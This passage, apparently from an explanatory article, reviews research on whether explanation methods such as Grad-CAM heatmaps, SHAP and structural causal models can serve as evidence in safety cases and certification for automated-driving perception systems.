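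The experiment is weaker evidence about the detector itself. The team chose the ten maps because they respond to lower bodies, so the maps were bound to become less active when the lower bodies were covered. Other feature maps may respond to heads and be enough to detect the person. The paper reports how active the maps were, but not how many masked pedestrians the detector missed. That number would show whether the detector really has this weakness. Real photographs of people with hidden legs would give a better estimate than images masked with black rectangles.

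An assurance claim point may still be the best place for a heatmap in a safety case. In the earlier example, the heatmap that made the engineer suspicious belongs there because it explains why a test set full of crosswalks wasn't good enough. The 36 misses among 2,000 people away from crosswalks directly support a claim about performance. If the heatmap turns out to be wrong, the developer has run an unnecessary test, but no safety claim depends on the heatmap.

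### Scoring explanation methods against the standards

Priyadershi and colleagues, all employees of NVIDIA, asked which explanation methods could supply the evidence that the standards call for. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, and spread them over seven stages of a system's life:

- hazard identification (4 criteria)
- safety requirements (2)
- data management (3)
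- model development (1)
- verification (2)
- runtime monitoring (3)
- incident investigation (4)

ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition activates an insufficiency, which causes an AI error that can spread through the system. Researchers used this description to derive a criterion that an explanation must contain a directed path from the input condition to the hazardous behavior.

The team then scored six methods by the type of output they produce, regardless of how well anyone implements them. A method gets two points if its output inherently contains what the criterion requires, one if it partly does, and none if it can't. SHAP gets no points for the directed path because it returns a ranked list of features, which doesn't show direction however accurate the list is. A counterfactual explanation gets one point because it suggests one path at a time.

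| Method | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model, a graph whose arrows show what affects what | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing, a related method | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasons from a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

To decide whether a stage needs a causal method, the team compares the best score among the two causal methods with the best among the other four:

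gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

For hazard identification, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best other method, counterfactual explanations, scores 3, a gap of 5/8, or 62.5%. The team considers causal methods necessary where the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also meet this threshold, each with a gap of 50%. At the other four stages, some other method scores at least as high.

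The rubric allows Grad-CAM only for verification. A heatmap doesn't identify a triggering condition, measure how much it matters or separate a cause from a symptom. The reasoning comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes questions about association, intervention and what would have happened otherwise. "Do detections and crosswalks occur together?" is about association, while "Would the detector still find this woman if we removed the crosswalk?" is about intervention. The team argues that no amount of engineering lets an associational method answer a question about intervention. This agrees with the experiments in which researchers had to edit the image to find out whether a highlighted cue mattered.

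"Admissible" means only that a heatmap is a suitable type of output for verification, and a particular heatmap may still be wrong. The team never ran Grad-CAM because it doesn't work with the architecture of the driving model they tested, so its column is based only on reasoning about the method.

### Objections to the rubric

The researchers scored the methods themselves, which they acknowledge is a limitation. When they changed single scores by one step, the same three stages still qualified, with gaps of at least 33%. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

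Changing one score at a time doesn't test the team's more basic choice to read the standards' requirements for causes in Pearl's strict sense. A safety engineer might mean only a well-reasoned account of how a failure came about, like the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash. That looser reading would change several scores at once, all in favor of the non-causal methods. The team admits that other readings would favor causal methods less. It also says that five of the 19 criteria, all in the three stages that qualified, formalize what the standards imply rather than state.

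The team's own experiment shows another weakness. They disturbed the images from 1,996 recorded drives in seven ways: brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. They then fitted a structural causal model to the results. The model linked only brightness, darkness and noise to a change in the planned path. With a less strict statistical threshold, it also linked fog. Comparing the disturbed drives directly with the clean ones showed an effect for all seven.

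The causal model also failed to help with diagnosis. The team correctly identified the disturbance from its later effects 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common one. SHAP, which the rubric does not allow for incident investigation, listed the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases where the path had shifted but the model's written reason had not. The team accepts that methods like SHAP can be useful for screening, as long as nobody presents them as the causal evidence itself.

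Priyadershi and colleagues undervalue the comparison that found all seven effects by treating it as correlational. They added the disturbances themselves, so comparing the disturbed drives with the clean ones measures the effect of an intervention, as their strict reading of "causal" requires. The rubric has no column for such direct experiments, which also include erasing crosswalks and counting the missed pedestrians.

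### How much harm do implausible outputs cause?

Pavlitska and colleagues assessed the risks of five limitations of neural networks in perception: poor generalization, high computing demands, lack of explainability, lack of plausibility and lack of robustness. They used the ratings from ISO 26262 for safety and a similar procedure from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 for deliberate attacks. They concluded that lack of plausibility has "a relatively low safety impact" but a higher security risk, because an attacker could place oddly shaped objects in a scene to mislead the vehicle. They rated this security risk as only medium, and the security risks from poor generalization and lack of robustness as high.

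The low rating for "lack of plausibility" applies to outputs that violate physical laws or common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, so it doesn't mean that plausibility checks are of little use. A missed pedestrian leaves an empty road, which looks plausible, and the assessment counts such failures under generalization or robustness. The low rating also doesn't apply to heatmaps, which belong under explainability. Pavlitska and colleagues don't consider lack of explainability directly hazardous, but they warn that it can hide other failures and recommend explanation methods and logging to address it.

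The rating also depends on the researchers' questionable assumption that a driver may be able to regain control if a false obstacle makes the car swerve or brake. But their assessment also covers vehicles that drive without a human ready to take over, and they take this into account for adversarial attacks. Doing the same for implausible outputs would usually raise the rating by one level in the ISO 26262 table. The researchers state that the ratings reflect their own judgment rather than accident data or the opinions of several experts.

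### What certifiers check

Between January and March 2024, Fresz's team interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about both AI and certification. The experts saw high potential in explanation methods for plausibility checks by developers, for finding biases and errors, and for understanding the data. Several had used the methods successfully for these purposes. The experts saw low potential in the methods for giving assurances about safety.

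They disagreed about whether explanations belong in certification. Some expected them to have little influence, because regulators can set performance thresholds and because explanations of complex systems become too complicated to be useful. Others argued that anything that exposes defects early should count, though only as minor evidence alongside testing and formal proof. Almost all of them thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least not without user studies. That would make it hard to write a pass/fail criterion of the kind ISO 21448 allows.

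The interviewers found the fifteen experts through their own professional contacts and asked them about AI in general rather than cars. A group this small can't represent all certifiers. But most of the experts work on explanation methods or know them well, so their doubts are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity.

According to two of the experts, certifiers check whether evidence has the form that the standards require, but have no process for checking whether it is correct. They assume that a manufacturer's documents describe the real product. This usually works for a test record or a circuit diagram, which is wrong only if someone made a mistake or lied. But an explanation method can produce a false heatmap even when everybody has followed the procedure honestly, so the problem affects every heatmap in a safety case. Fresz and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could guarantee that their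 explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods, or that certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced the explanations, which would require expert knowledge of the methods.

Another expert pointed out that ordinary software testing relies on two assumptions that aren't safe for neural networks. Testers assume that a result for one input holds for a whole class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer doesn't make errors that look random. Certifiers who reject heatmaps and rely on tests alone therefore still have to ask whether the test images cover the right cases. Burton's confidence arguments address this question.

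One expert made a more radical suggestion, that certifiers approve an automated vehicle if they expect it to reduce deaths and injuries overall. This would give less weight to explanations and more to crash statistics, although a new release has no crash statistics yet.

Certifiers could ask for evidence that makes a misleading heatmap easier to detect. A manufacturer could train a copy of its detector to rely on a planted cue and submit heatmaps from both versions without saying which is which. If the assessor couldn't tell them apart, she would have good reason to disregard the heatmaps.
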